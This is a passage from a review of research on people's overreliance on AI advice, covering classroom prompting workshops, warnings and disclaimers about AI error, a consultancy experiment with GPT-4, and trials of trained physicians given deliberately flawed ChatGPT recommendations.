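The likely reason is that untrained pupils did not know what a prompt needed to contain. A pupil who rewrites a complete prompt in her own words may drop the detail that made it work and get a general answer from the chatbot. Abdelghani and colleagues had found that complete suggested prompts led to a good reply 84.4% of the time. Pupils' own prompts did so only 38.9% of the time, not far above the 31.1% for incomplete suggestions.

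A lesson that teaches doubt may lead pupils to reject good help, which does them little harm if they can find an equally good alternative but a lot if they can't. If the workshop had taught pupils to distrust suggested prompts without teaching them to write better ones, it could well have lowered their scores. Similarly, a student who rejects a correct AI answer may lose little if she can solve the problem herself.

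But the evidence for this is weak. At the rates in the table, the 40 untrained pupils replaced only about 25 complete prompts between them. Pupils also chose which prompts to replace, and they may have chosen those for problems they did not understand and would have scored badly on anyway. Similarly, trained pupils who asked follow-up questions after incomplete prompts wrote answers about 5 points better, but they may have been more capable or more interested to begin with.

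### Doubts about the comparison

The most serious problem is that pupils were assigned to the workshop by class timetable rather than at random. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but nobody measured their ability in science, and a gap of one point out of 20 could easily come from one stronger class. Random assignment matters here because untrained pupils differ so much from one sample to another. In the earlier study, pupils asked only seven follow-up questions after inefficient prompts. In the later one, untrained pupils asked a follow-up question in 28% of such cases. The newer chatbot or greater experience with AI may explain some of that change, but such a large difference between two untrained groups makes it harder to attribute the whole gap at this school to the workshop.

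Another 27 pupils, about a quarter of those trained, attended the workshop but missed the test at the end of the school year. If they were less diligent than the others, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. This bias may be partly offset because untrained pupils who were away on test day were also left out, but only the trained pupils had to be present on two occasions to be counted. The researchers also excluded 19 pupils who did not finish the exercises.

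The untrained pupils had no other lesson. Two days before the test, adults had told the trained pupils to add context and ask follow-up questions, and the test recorded whether they did. Some may have done so because they thought the researchers wanted it. The study had no later test. One given weeks afterwards by someone unconnected with the workshop would show whether the habits last. The study also provides little evidence about what pupils can do without a chatbot, because all of them had one throughout.

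The results for prompts are not direct evidence about overreliance. Accepting a poor suggested prompt is closer to being careless about a question than to believing a wrong answer. Pupils could accept an incomplete prompt, notice that the reply was too vague, and fix it with a second question. They could also write an excellent prompt and then believe a false reply. Outside the experiment, they would usually have no suggested prompt to judge. Clerc and colleagues accept this and use the choice of prompt to find out whether pupils noticed missing information.

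### Self-ratings did not predict behaviour

Before working on the problems, pupils completed a 24-item questionnaire about AI, on topics such as their attitude to it, how much they trusted it, and how useful and easy they found it. A second questionnaire covered metacognition, meaning how well they thought they monitored and managed their own learning. Neither predicted how pupils behaved with the chatbot or how well they did. The correlation with scores was .01 for the AI questionnaire and .04 for the metacognition one. With 116 pupils, the study could have missed a weak link, but a strong one is unlikely.

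This result conflicts with the earlier study, in which pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at judging both prompts and replies, and those who reported better control over their learning judged prompts better. The later study used much the same AI questionnaire and the same problems, with nearly twice as many pupils. The earlier links may have appeared by chance, since there were many possible links to find, or they may hold only in some schools. Clerc and colleagues warn that nobody has validated the AI questionnaire for this age group, and a poor questionnaire can hide a real link. The AI questionnaire also asks more about attitudes than knowledge, so finding no link with its scores doesn't show that objective literacy is useless.

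Trained pupils' answers to the AI questionnaire barely changed after the workshop. On the 4-point scale, attitude to AI rose by 0.11 and the score for fairness and ethics by 0.13, and neither change remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This suggests that a two-hour workshop that included invented facts and biased answers did not turn pupils against AI, which is some reassurance about algorithm aversion. But a school that judged the workshop by such a survey would probably conclude that it had no effect.

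### Other classroom trials

Several recent trials have stronger designs in some respects but measure different things. Xiao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction*, randomly assigned 979 students in a university programming course to one of four short lessons. All four encouraged students to use AI as a tutor rather than as a source of finished code. One was only a written reminder. In another, students read comic-style stories about good prompts, and in a third they chose the parts of a good prompt from a list. In the most demanding lesson, they chose the parts and then wrote the whole prompt, with automatic feedback.

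Students in all four groups improved at writing prompts, and the more a lesson asked them to do, the more they improved. This supports the French researchers' decision to spend workshop time on practice. But no lesson led to better final exam marks than another. The analysis includes only the 431 students (44%) who gave valid responses at every stage, which makes the comparison between the randomly assigned groups less reliable. The final exam also included a prompt-writing question as a delayed test, which the French study lacked. But the researchers graded students' prompts, and a student who can ask for a hint instead of a solution may still believe a wrong hint.

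Practice can also raise confidence faster than skill. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) had secondary pupils in East Asia write prompts for three imagined study situations, with automatic feedback on each. By the third, more pupils gave the chatbot the background to their question. Their prompts did not improve in relevance, conciseness or clarity of purpose, but most pupils had done well on these from the start. Their confidence in using AI to learn rose by 10.4% on average. The study had no untrained group, and pupils may have given more background simply because the third situation called for more than the first.

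*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) provides better evidence that guidance can change results outside a lesson. Gallegos ran two randomised trials in Chile with about 300 economics and business students who had access to a chatbot built for their econometrics course. E-mails that only encouraged students to use the chatbot raised reported use but did not improve midterm results. Before the final exam, a random half received three e-mails on how to learn with it, which advised them to ask for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions and to check its answers. They scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the exam, and their pass rate was 12 percentage points higher. They also reported using the chatbot more like a tutor. Gallegos did not measure whether they checked its answers or caught more of its mistakes.

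*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) comes closest to the question of overreliance. It reports a trial of 480 vocational students in Chongqing, China, which Xiong registered in August, after collecting the data. Xiong assigned 24 whole classes at random. Over four weekly sessions, with less help each time, some students learned a routine for making decisions: define the decision, review the evidence, compare the alternatives, settle the criteria, then act and update. Students trained with AI, with or without this routine, then judged the same ten pieces of AI advice. Some pieces were right, and others contained factual errors, ignored a constraint or lacked necessary information.

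This design can show whether students learned to tell good advice from bad or only became more cautious. Xiong recorded their judgements before and after they saw the advice, and planned to count both the wrong judgements they corrected and the right ones they changed to wrong ones. No results had appeared when he registered the trial, but because he registered it late, outsiders cannot verify that he fixed the analysis in advance. Dropout also differed between the groups. Of the 120 students who had learned the routine with AI, 114 took the advice test, compared with 103 of the 120 who had used AI without the routine. Students took a delayed test without AI, so it can show whether they kept the routine but not whether they still caught the AI's mistakes.

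## Warnings of AI error compared with lessons in prompting

The French workshop taught pupils that chatbots make mistakes and also how to get better answers from them. Other researchers have tested the two kinds of lesson separately. Warnings reduced overreliance in some experiments but not in others, and they worked best on a task so easy that people lost nothing by ignoring the AI. Prompting lessons may make people do worse when the AI is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, management consultants worked on a case chosen so that GPT-4 would mislead them. Those who had studied an overview of prompting did worse than those given GPT-4 without the overview, though the difference could be due to chance.

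A *general warning* is a statement that an AI system can be wrong, sometimes with a figure for how often. A *specific warning* identifies the cases in which the system is likely to be wrong, as Chiang and Yin's caution about unfamiliar data did. *Usage training* teaches people to get better results from a system, for instance by writing better prompts.

### A biased AI and an invented disease

In three experiments, Vicente and Matute asked people to imagine they were clinicians looking for a rare, made-up disease. Participants saw tissue samples containing dark and light cells. Some learned that a majority of dark cells meant the patient was ill, and others learned that a majority of light cells did. After some practice, they classified 60 samples, each with a simulated AI's recommendation above it. They then classified 25 more without the AI.

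In each experiment, the AI misdiagnosed ten of the 60 samples, all of the same kind. In the first experiment it got every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells wrong, and in the other two it got every sample with the reverse proportions wrong. It made no mistakes on the first ten samples, so that participants wouldn't form a bad first impression of it. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, a participant who misdiagnosed a sample had either accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice, depending on whether the AI was wrong about that sample.

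All 175 university students in the first experiment read that the system offered recommendations to help doctors. One group also read that 20% of these recommendations were wrong, and another read that 80% were correct. In the second and third experiments, which recruited people online, everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. The warned groups also read that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. In the third experiment, one group read the warning but never had access to the AI.

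| | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on mirror-image samples, where it was right | Same kind of error later, with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| No accuracy figure (59 people) | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| "80% correct" (52) | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" (64) | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Not warned (98) | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Warned (100) | 17% | 6% | 14% |
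| **Experiment 3** | | | |
| Not warned (84) | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Warned (81) | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Warned, never had the AI (78) | 4% | 13% | 6% |

The first experiment does not support Vicente and Matute's conclusion that it is better to tell people how often an AI is wrong than how often it is right. A direct comparison of those two groups found no reliable difference (p = .997 for the later AI-assisted samples). The only reliable difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and students who read no figure, and it appeared only in those later samples. By then the students without a figure had begun to follow the AI more, while the "20% wrong" group stayed as cautious as before. Vicente and Matute also describe earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which people accepted less advice after reading an accuracy figure, whether it gave the share of right or wrong answers.

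The warning worked most clearly in the second experiment, where overreliance was 17% among people who were warned and 30% among the others. The difference was significant across all the samples of the kind the AI got wrong (p = .005). However, the people who were not warned had read only praise of AI, which may have made them more trusting and so caused some of the gap.

The third experiment repeated the second with almost the same instructions, but this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Warned people accepted 32% of the wrong advice and unwarned people accepted 35%. People who never had the AI made errors on only 4% of the same samples.

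The two experiments used the same warning and the same task, so they can reasonably be combined. The precision-weighted mean of their published averages is a fall in overreliance of about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). So the warning probably helps a little, but far too little to undo the harm from the AI's errors.

### Whether people kept making the AI's mistake

After the researchers switched the AI off, many people kept making its mistake. In the third experiment, unwarned people misdiagnosed 24% of the samples that the AI had got wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help (p = .001). The unwarned people had learned the error from the AI, even though they knew the rule and could see the cells.

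Warned people made the error 15% of the time at this stage. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected them, because this rate did not differ significantly from that of people who had never had the AI. But it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's rate either, so the third experiment alone cannot show that the warning protected them.

In the combined data, the same calculation shows that the warning lowered errors with the AI off by about 12 percentage points, with an interval from 5 to 18. The warning may have worked better with the AI off because people no longer had a recommendation on the screen to contradict.

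The researchers also included some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had read the warning classified these in line with the AI's bias 59% of the time, compared with 66% for people who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy figures in the first experiment also had no reliable effect on how people classified such samples.

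### Whether warned people rejected right advice

The warnings hardly increased underreliance. On the mirror-image samples, where the AI was right, warned people's error rate was at most two percentage points higher than unwarned people's, and on the easier samples almost nobody made errors. Since overreliance fell with little or no rise in underreliance, warned people seem to have become better at telling when the AI was right.

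The task was too easy to show that, though. In the third experiment, people working alone misclassified only about 3% of the 60 samples. Someone who read the warning and then ignored the AI would still get nearly every sample right, and so would agree with almost all of the AI's right advice. In the data, she would look like someone who was excellent at telling right advice from wrong.

Ignoring the AI was the best policy. People who had it made about four errors in the 60 samples, whether or not they had read the warning, while people without it made about two. Vicente and Matute accept that the task was easy, but point out that organisations also introduce AI to save time or staff, even where people would do better alone. That is a good reason to study such tasks, but we can't infer from this study what the same warning would do where people need the AI's help.

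Warnings can also make people distrust a good system. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues, in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. They recommend that warnings match a system's real accuracy.

### Disclaimers on harder questions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used questions on which people did need help. They asked 400 online workers to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People first answered each question alone, then saw advice generated with GPT-4o and answered again. They could earn a small bonus for accuracy. On the LSAT questions, the researchers made the advice right half the time.

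One group saw plain advice with an explanation. For a second group, the researchers added the same reminder to every answer, telling readers to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their full situation. This disclaimer is mild because it covers missing context but not the possibility that the answer is false. A third group saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw the argument without the final answer and had to work out the advice.

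The LSAT results below leave out cases where a person's first answer already matched the advice. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Discrimination (d') | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
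| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% | 0.53 | +0.07 |

On these figures, the disclaimer worked as a warning should, since people accepted less wrong advice and slightly more right advice. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance as the share of right advice that people accepted divided by the share of wrong advice they accepted. The disclaimer raised that ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04), and no other version of the advice raised it significantly.

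But this is weak evidence. Neither the fall in overreliance (p = .05) nor the fall in underreliance (p = .2) meets the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also tested the ratio twelve times, since they tested each of three interventions once on the LSAT questions and at three thresholds on the jars. With that many tests, a single p-value of .04 is not very surprising.

Bo and colleagues appear to have used one-sided tests. In a few places they report p-values of .4 or .5 for two rates that are the same to two decimal places, where a two-sided test would give a value close to 1. If so, the two-sided p-value for the disclaimer's ratio would be about .08. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve people's final answers.

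The disclaimer looks less effective in the jar task. Here, following advice means moving more than halfway towards it. People who saw plain advice followed 80% of the good advice and 61% of the bad. Those who saw the disclaimer followed 74% and 53%. Discrimination between good and bad advice stays at about 0.56, while response bias moves from −0.56 to −0.36. This pattern is consistent with general caution, although neither the fall for good advice nor the fall for bad advice is significant on its own.

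Bo and colleagues themselves are careful about all this. They conclude that the interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

Making people more cautious was also a doubtful goal for the LSAT questions. People were right 36.0% of the time on their own and 46.1% after seeing the AI's advice. If they had always followed the advice, they would have been right about half the time. To do much better, they had to recognise which advice was right. Someone who always chose correctly between her own answer and the AI's would have scored 62.1%.

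People's confidence was a poor guide to when they should follow the AI. Across all versions of the LSAT advice, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than after they had made the right choice (p = .02). People who saw the disclaimer and followed the advice did gain less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But each person answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

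### A prompting overview for consultants

A prompting lesson is meant to make AI more useful, and the best-known test of one took place in May and June 2023 at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) report on 758 of the firm's consultants, who did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" is the paper's term for the uneven limits of what AI can do. AI may help a consultant with one task but give misleading answers on another that seems equally hard.

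The researchers gave 373 of the consultants a case that GPT-4 would get wrong from the instructions and files unless the user guided it. The consultants had to advise the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

The researchers randomly assigned these consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompting. The overview included videos and documents showing effective ways to use the tool.

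| | No AI (129 people) | GPT-4 (119) | GPT-4 and overview (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Graders' rating of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Access to GPT-4 clearly did harm here. Taken together, the two groups with AI were right 19 percentage points less often than the group without it, and each of them did significantly worse than that group. (The paper's abstract gives the gap as 19%, but it means percentage points.)

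The evidence that the overview made things worse is much less certain. The two groups with AI differed by 10.6 points, with p-values between .082 and .095 depending on what else the analysis took into account. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about 1. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that prompt training backfires, but it does give a reason to doubt that such training protects people. The consultants could have guided GPT-4 to the right answer, and those who had learned about prompting were no better at doing so.

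The difference in time is more reliable. Consultants with the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone (p = .022, and below .001 after adjusting for each person's speed on an earlier task). They may have become more efficient or checked less.

The other 385 consultants worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, which GPT-4 handled well. Graders gave their work an average of 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the overview. The small gain from adding the overview was statistically significant in the main analysis. The overview may have made people more willing to use whatever GPT-4 produced, which would explain why it helped slightly here and perhaps did more harm where GPT-4 performed poorly. The experiment can't confirm this, because different consultants did the two sets of tasks and nobody counted how much right and wrong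 advice each person accepted.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may solve a task on which an older one misled people. The experiment now provides evidence about how skilled people behave when an AI is wrong, but little about which tasks current systems get wrong. It also included only one task on which GPT-4 misled people.

Later work supports the broader pattern. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, found that AI brought larger gains when people created content than when they made decisions. Later trials of prompting lessons have mostly measured outcomes other than whether students catch more of the AI's mistakes. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Gallegos tested this.

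### Why the type of instruction might matter

A general warning may do little because people soon discover that the AI makes mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 81% of the people who had no warning said they had noticed errors. Those who noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at about 19% on average, close to the true 17%. As a group, these people still accepted a third of the AI's wrong advice.

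People can't decide whether to follow an AI from its error rate alone, even an accurate one, because the decision also depends on how well they do the task without it. Suppose a warning correctly states that 20% of an AI's recommendations are wrong, and a person can't tell which ones. She should ignore the AI if she would be right 98% of the time alone, but accept everything it says if she would be right only 40% of the time. This may be why a warning could reduce errors in an easy task without any apparent downside, and why nobody should assume that it would do the same in a hard one.

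A specific warning gives people something to check. In the invented disease task, the warning could have been to look again whenever neither colour clearly dominated. That would have covered 20 of the 60 samples, including all ten that the AI got wrong. No group received such a warning, so even the message with a percentage counts as general.

Directing people to particular parts of an answer helps only if the mistakes are there. The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment marked words that the model had been less likely to produce, but a model can give a false answer in words that it rated as highly probable. On the LSAT questions, people who saw the highlighting accepted less wrong advice but also less right advice, and they rated the AI as less accurate. The colour-coded confidence signals that other researchers have given doctors also help only if they are a good guide to the errors.

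Checking the advice also has to be worth the effort. When Bo and colleagues left out the last step of the jar calculation, people had to do the sum themselves to learn what the AI advised. People then followed good and bad advice equally often, 45% of the time (again counting only moves of more than halfway toward the advice). The extra work made them less likely to follow the advice but didn't help them judge it.

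The worry about prompting lessons is that as people get better at getting answers from AI, they will become more confident in those answers. A consultant who has just learned to write good prompts may take a fluent, well-organised reply as a sign that her prompt worked. Graders, who did not know the right recommendation, found the arguments from both groups with AI more persuasive than those from the group without it, and the consultants may have been persuaded in the same way. MIT Sloan quotes Dell'Acqua as saying that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

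That explanation fits the shorter working times, but the paper reports no measure of the consultants' confidence, so it remains a guess. People may instead have handed more of the work to GPT-4 because the overview showed them how, not because they trusted it more. The difference in correct answers may also be due to chance.

A prompting lesson need not have this effect if, like the French workshop, it also teaches people to spot problems. For the consultants, that would have meant learning to check routinely whether GPT-4's recommendation fitted both the interview notes and the spreadsheet.

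## Twenty hours of AI training for physicians in Pakistan

The management consultants had only videos and documents about prompting, but physicians in Pakistan took a 20-hour course that also covered how to judge a chatbot's answers. Even so, they scored about 14 percentage points lower on a set of test cases when ChatGPT's advice was wrong in half the cases than when it was always right.

Every doctor in that trial had taken the course, so we can't tell from the result whether the course helped. The trial was the second of three randomised trials run by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues. None of the three included untrained doctors.

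| Trial | Doctors | What the researchers compared | Adjusted difference in score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024–25 | 58 | GPT-4o against no AI | 27.5 points higher with GPT-4o (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Second, 2025 | 44 | GPT-4o advice with errors in three of six cases against advice with none | 14.0 points lower with errors (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Third, 2026 | 72 | ChatGPT-5.1 advice with errors in three of six cases, with and without warning signals | 7.6 points higher with signals (1.4 to 13.9) |

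### What doctors gained from using ChatGPT

The first trial gives an idea of what doctors would lose by distrusting AI too much. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 60 AI-trained doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, with or without a language model. The doctors had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%.

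The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes how doctors were scored. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and suggested up to three next steps. They earned points for each part, so a doctor could name the wrong disease and still get a reasonable score.

Doctors took about ten minutes per case with or without the model, so there is no sign that they used it to work faster. The consultants with GPT-4, by contrast, had finished sooner than their colleagues.

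On its own, the model scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who had access to it. Underreliance probably explains some of this gap, but the doctors may also have asked the model poor questions or not consulted it at all. Still, doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the university where Qazi works. Qazi says these cases involved red flags and contextual details that the model seems to have missed.

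A doctor who distrusted the model too much to ever open it would have lost all 27.5 points. That figure already accounts for the model's own mistakes, because the researchers had not yet planted or removed any errors. A doctor who didn't use the model for a random third of her cases would have lost about 9 points, even after allowing for the wrong answers she avoided.

An earlier American trial with a similar scoring system, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found almost no benefit from GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors who had it and 74% for those who didn't. The American doctors had no comparable course, so the training might explain the much larger gain in Pakistan. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that AI support may help more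 when it comes with AI-literacy training.

But the American doctors already scored 74% without AI, against 42.6% in Pakistan, so they had much less to gain. The two trials also used different models and took place in very different health systems. Qazi's team concluded that their result underlined a "critical need for AI education", and LUMS calls training in how to evaluate AI output essential. They may be right, but both groups in the trial took the course, so it can't show whether the training was needed.

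### How the researchers tested doctors with wrong advice

The second trial tested what trained doctors do when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the 20-hour course as covering what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate AI output critically. To take part, doctors needed at least ten hours of such training, including hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation.

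The practice in prompting can't have helped the doctors much in the test, because the researchers had prepared ChatGPT's recommendation for each case in advance. The doctors could only read it and judge it. The Estonian students were in much the same position with their screenshots.

Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each worked through six cases in 75 minutes. Half were offered GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half were offered recommendations for the same cases, but the researchers had put errors into three of the six. All the doctors could use their ordinary reference sources and could choose whether to look at the AI's advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted it.

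*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Finding such errors takes medical knowledge, which a course on language models doesn't teach.

Three graders who did not know which group a doctor belonged to marked the answers.

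| | Advice without errors (22 doctors) | Errors in three of six cases (22 doctors) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These are averages across all six cases, and the researchers had altered only three of them. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points per flawed case and the score for the most likely diagnosis by about 37. The drop would be larger among doctors who read the flawed advice, since roughly three in ten participants never consulted the AI.

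Algorithm aversion could also have lowered the average. A doctor who noticed an error may have stopped trusting ChatGPT and then ignored its good advice on a later case. An overall score can't separate this effect from overreliance in the flawed cases.

### Were the doctors misled, or did they just lack help?

The researchers attribute the lower scores to automation bias. But the doctors in the comparison group had correct advice, which helps a lot, so that help may explain part of the gap.

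A doctor who recognizes a flawed recommendation and works out the case herself has not been misled, but she would still probably score lower than a colleague who was given the right answer. In the first trial, access to the model raised scores by 27.5 points, which suggests the size of that gap. Each flawed case in the second trial seems to have lowered scores by almost the same amount, 28 points. In principle, that whole 28-point drop could have appeared even if no doctor had believed any of the errors.

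The two figures are probably close by coincidence, because the trials had different participants and may have used different cases. Some of the doctors were very likely misled, but the 14 points don't measure overreliance. A third group working on the same six cases without AI would have shown whether flawed advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone.

Other experiments provide more direct evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians from 21 countries answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the correct answer. When the physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted its answer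 64% of the time. Overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Radiologists did far worse in an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. Experience gave some protection, but very experienced readers were still correct only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. This study also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, but it is hard to believe that even inexperienced radiologists would be correct only a fifth of the time on their own.

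### What an untrained group would add

Chanda and colleagues cite the second Pakistani trial as a case in which flawed suggestions reduced accuracy "despite AI-literacy training". The trial supports only the conclusion that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. The quoted phrase could easily be read to mean that the training did nothing, but the trial does not show whether the doctors would have done much worse without it or just as badly.

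To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give them all a mixture of right and wrong advice. Suppose that trained doctors scored 85% on cases with right advice and 57% on cases with wrong advice, which is roughly what the second trial suggests. If untrained doctors scored 85% and 45%, the course would have protected doctors from wrong advice without lowering their scores on cases with right advice. If untrained doctors scored 92% and 50%, the course would have made doctors warier of all advice, lowering their scores on cases with right advice by as much as it raised them on cases with wrong advice. The existing trial is compatible with both results, and a hospital deciding whether to pay for the course would want to know which is true.

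Random assignment to the course matters because doctors who sign up for 20 hours of AI training are unlikely to be typical. They may be keener on AI than their colleagues, or more worried about it. Comparing them with doctors who never applied would mix up the effect of the course with their reasons for taking it. One practical way to randomize is to admit all the applicants but have half of them, chosen at random, wait until after the test.

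Such a trial would also have to be larger. In *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the researchers planned for 25 doctors per group, enough to detect an 8-point difference between two groups. The effect of training on the harm from errors is a difference between two such differences, which is harder to measure. If the researchers added two untrained groups of 22 to the existing trial, the margin of error on that comparison would be about 8 points either way. They could then easily miss the benefit of a useful course, such as one that cut the loss from 20 points to 14.

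The twenty-hour training was long enough to have a real chance of working, but the study had no group to compare the trained doctors with. The Estonian experiment did have a comparison group, though its lesson took four minutes.

### Wrong advice from colleagues

In a published reply to the second trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu point out that wrong information from human colleagues misleads doctors too. They argue against uniform scepticism towards AI.

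Their first point is that the problem in the trial may not be specific to AI. Doctors might have followed the same flawed recommendations just as often if a senior colleague had written them. The problem would then be that people defer to confident advice from a source that is usually good, and practice in checking any second opinion would make more sense than a course about language models. The researchers could test this by giving doctors identical text, labeled as written by either ChatGPT or a specialist.

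The first trial's figures support the second point. If errors in half the cases lowered scores by 14 points, errors in one case out of ten would lower them by about 3, assuming each error did the same damage. Refusing the AI's help altogether would lower them by more than 27.

This comparison is rough, and two things could make scepticism look better. When errors are rare, doctors may become less alert, so each error may do more damage than in a trial where half the advice was bad. The score also ignores how serious a mistake is. A doctor loses a point or two for leaving out a supporting finding, and the same for picking a wrong diagnosis that might send a patient home with a blood clot. Still, with a model as helpful as the one in the first trial, general distrust would be the better policy only if doctors were very careless with rare errors or the errors were very dangerous.

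Doctors could avoid that choice if something told them which recommendations to doubt.

### Adding colour-coded signals to training

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to provide such a signal in the third trial, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two trained doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

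ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which reproduces the registration, explains how the researchers planned to choose the colour. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light:

- red, if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests
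- orange, if it was above that accuracy but below 100%
- green, only if it was 100%, and even then with a standard safety warning

The cues appeared when a doctor opened the panel with the AI's advice, so anyone who ignored the advice would not have seen them.

Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher than doctors without them (p = .016). Both groups had been trained, so the cues seem to have provided a benefit beyond that of the training. The size of that benefit is uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 points.

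The preprint's abstract gives this gain only for all six cases together. Three cases were flawed and three were sound, so the overall gain is the average of the gains on each kind. The cues may have raised scores by about 15 points on the flawed cases and left the sound ones unchanged, which would mean doctors had become better at telling good advice from bad. They may also have raised scores by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 5 on the sound ones. The overall gain would be about the same, but some doctors would have begun rejecting good advice. If the AI were wrong one time in ten, cues with the first effect would still help a little, while cues with the second would do more harm than good. Qazi and colleagues planned to compare the effect across the different colours, which would be better evidence than the overall gain of whether doctors could tell good advice from bad.

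The rule for the red light could well encourage underreliance. Suppose that ChatGPT gets 90% of the test questions right and that the three models give a recommendation an average rating of 88%. The light turns red, but if the ratings are accurate, the recommendation has an 88% chance of being right. Rechecking it would take a doctor a few minutes, but assuming that red means "wrong" would usually be a mistake.

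The signal may also have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital, because the researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations on purpose. A language model that can diagnose the case correctly can probably detect such errors. But if ChatGPT gets a rare disease wrong because little has been published about it, the other models may well make the same mistake and approve the answer. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself, which is bad at detecting gaps in its own knowledge. A fair test would use errors that the AI had made on its own.

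The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The traffic light probably did more, because it changes from case to case, like a specific warning, while the accuracy figure stays the same. Doctors also may not need the course to benefit from the light, since someone with no training can understand a red signal. If untrained doctors gained just as much, a hospital might do better to spend its money on the display.

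### When the cue itself is misleading

A cue that is usually right can do a lot of harm when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues tested a dermatology system that displayed passages from textbooks and guidelines beside each of its answers. Physicians judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, then decided whether to change their own answers.

The table covers cases where the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

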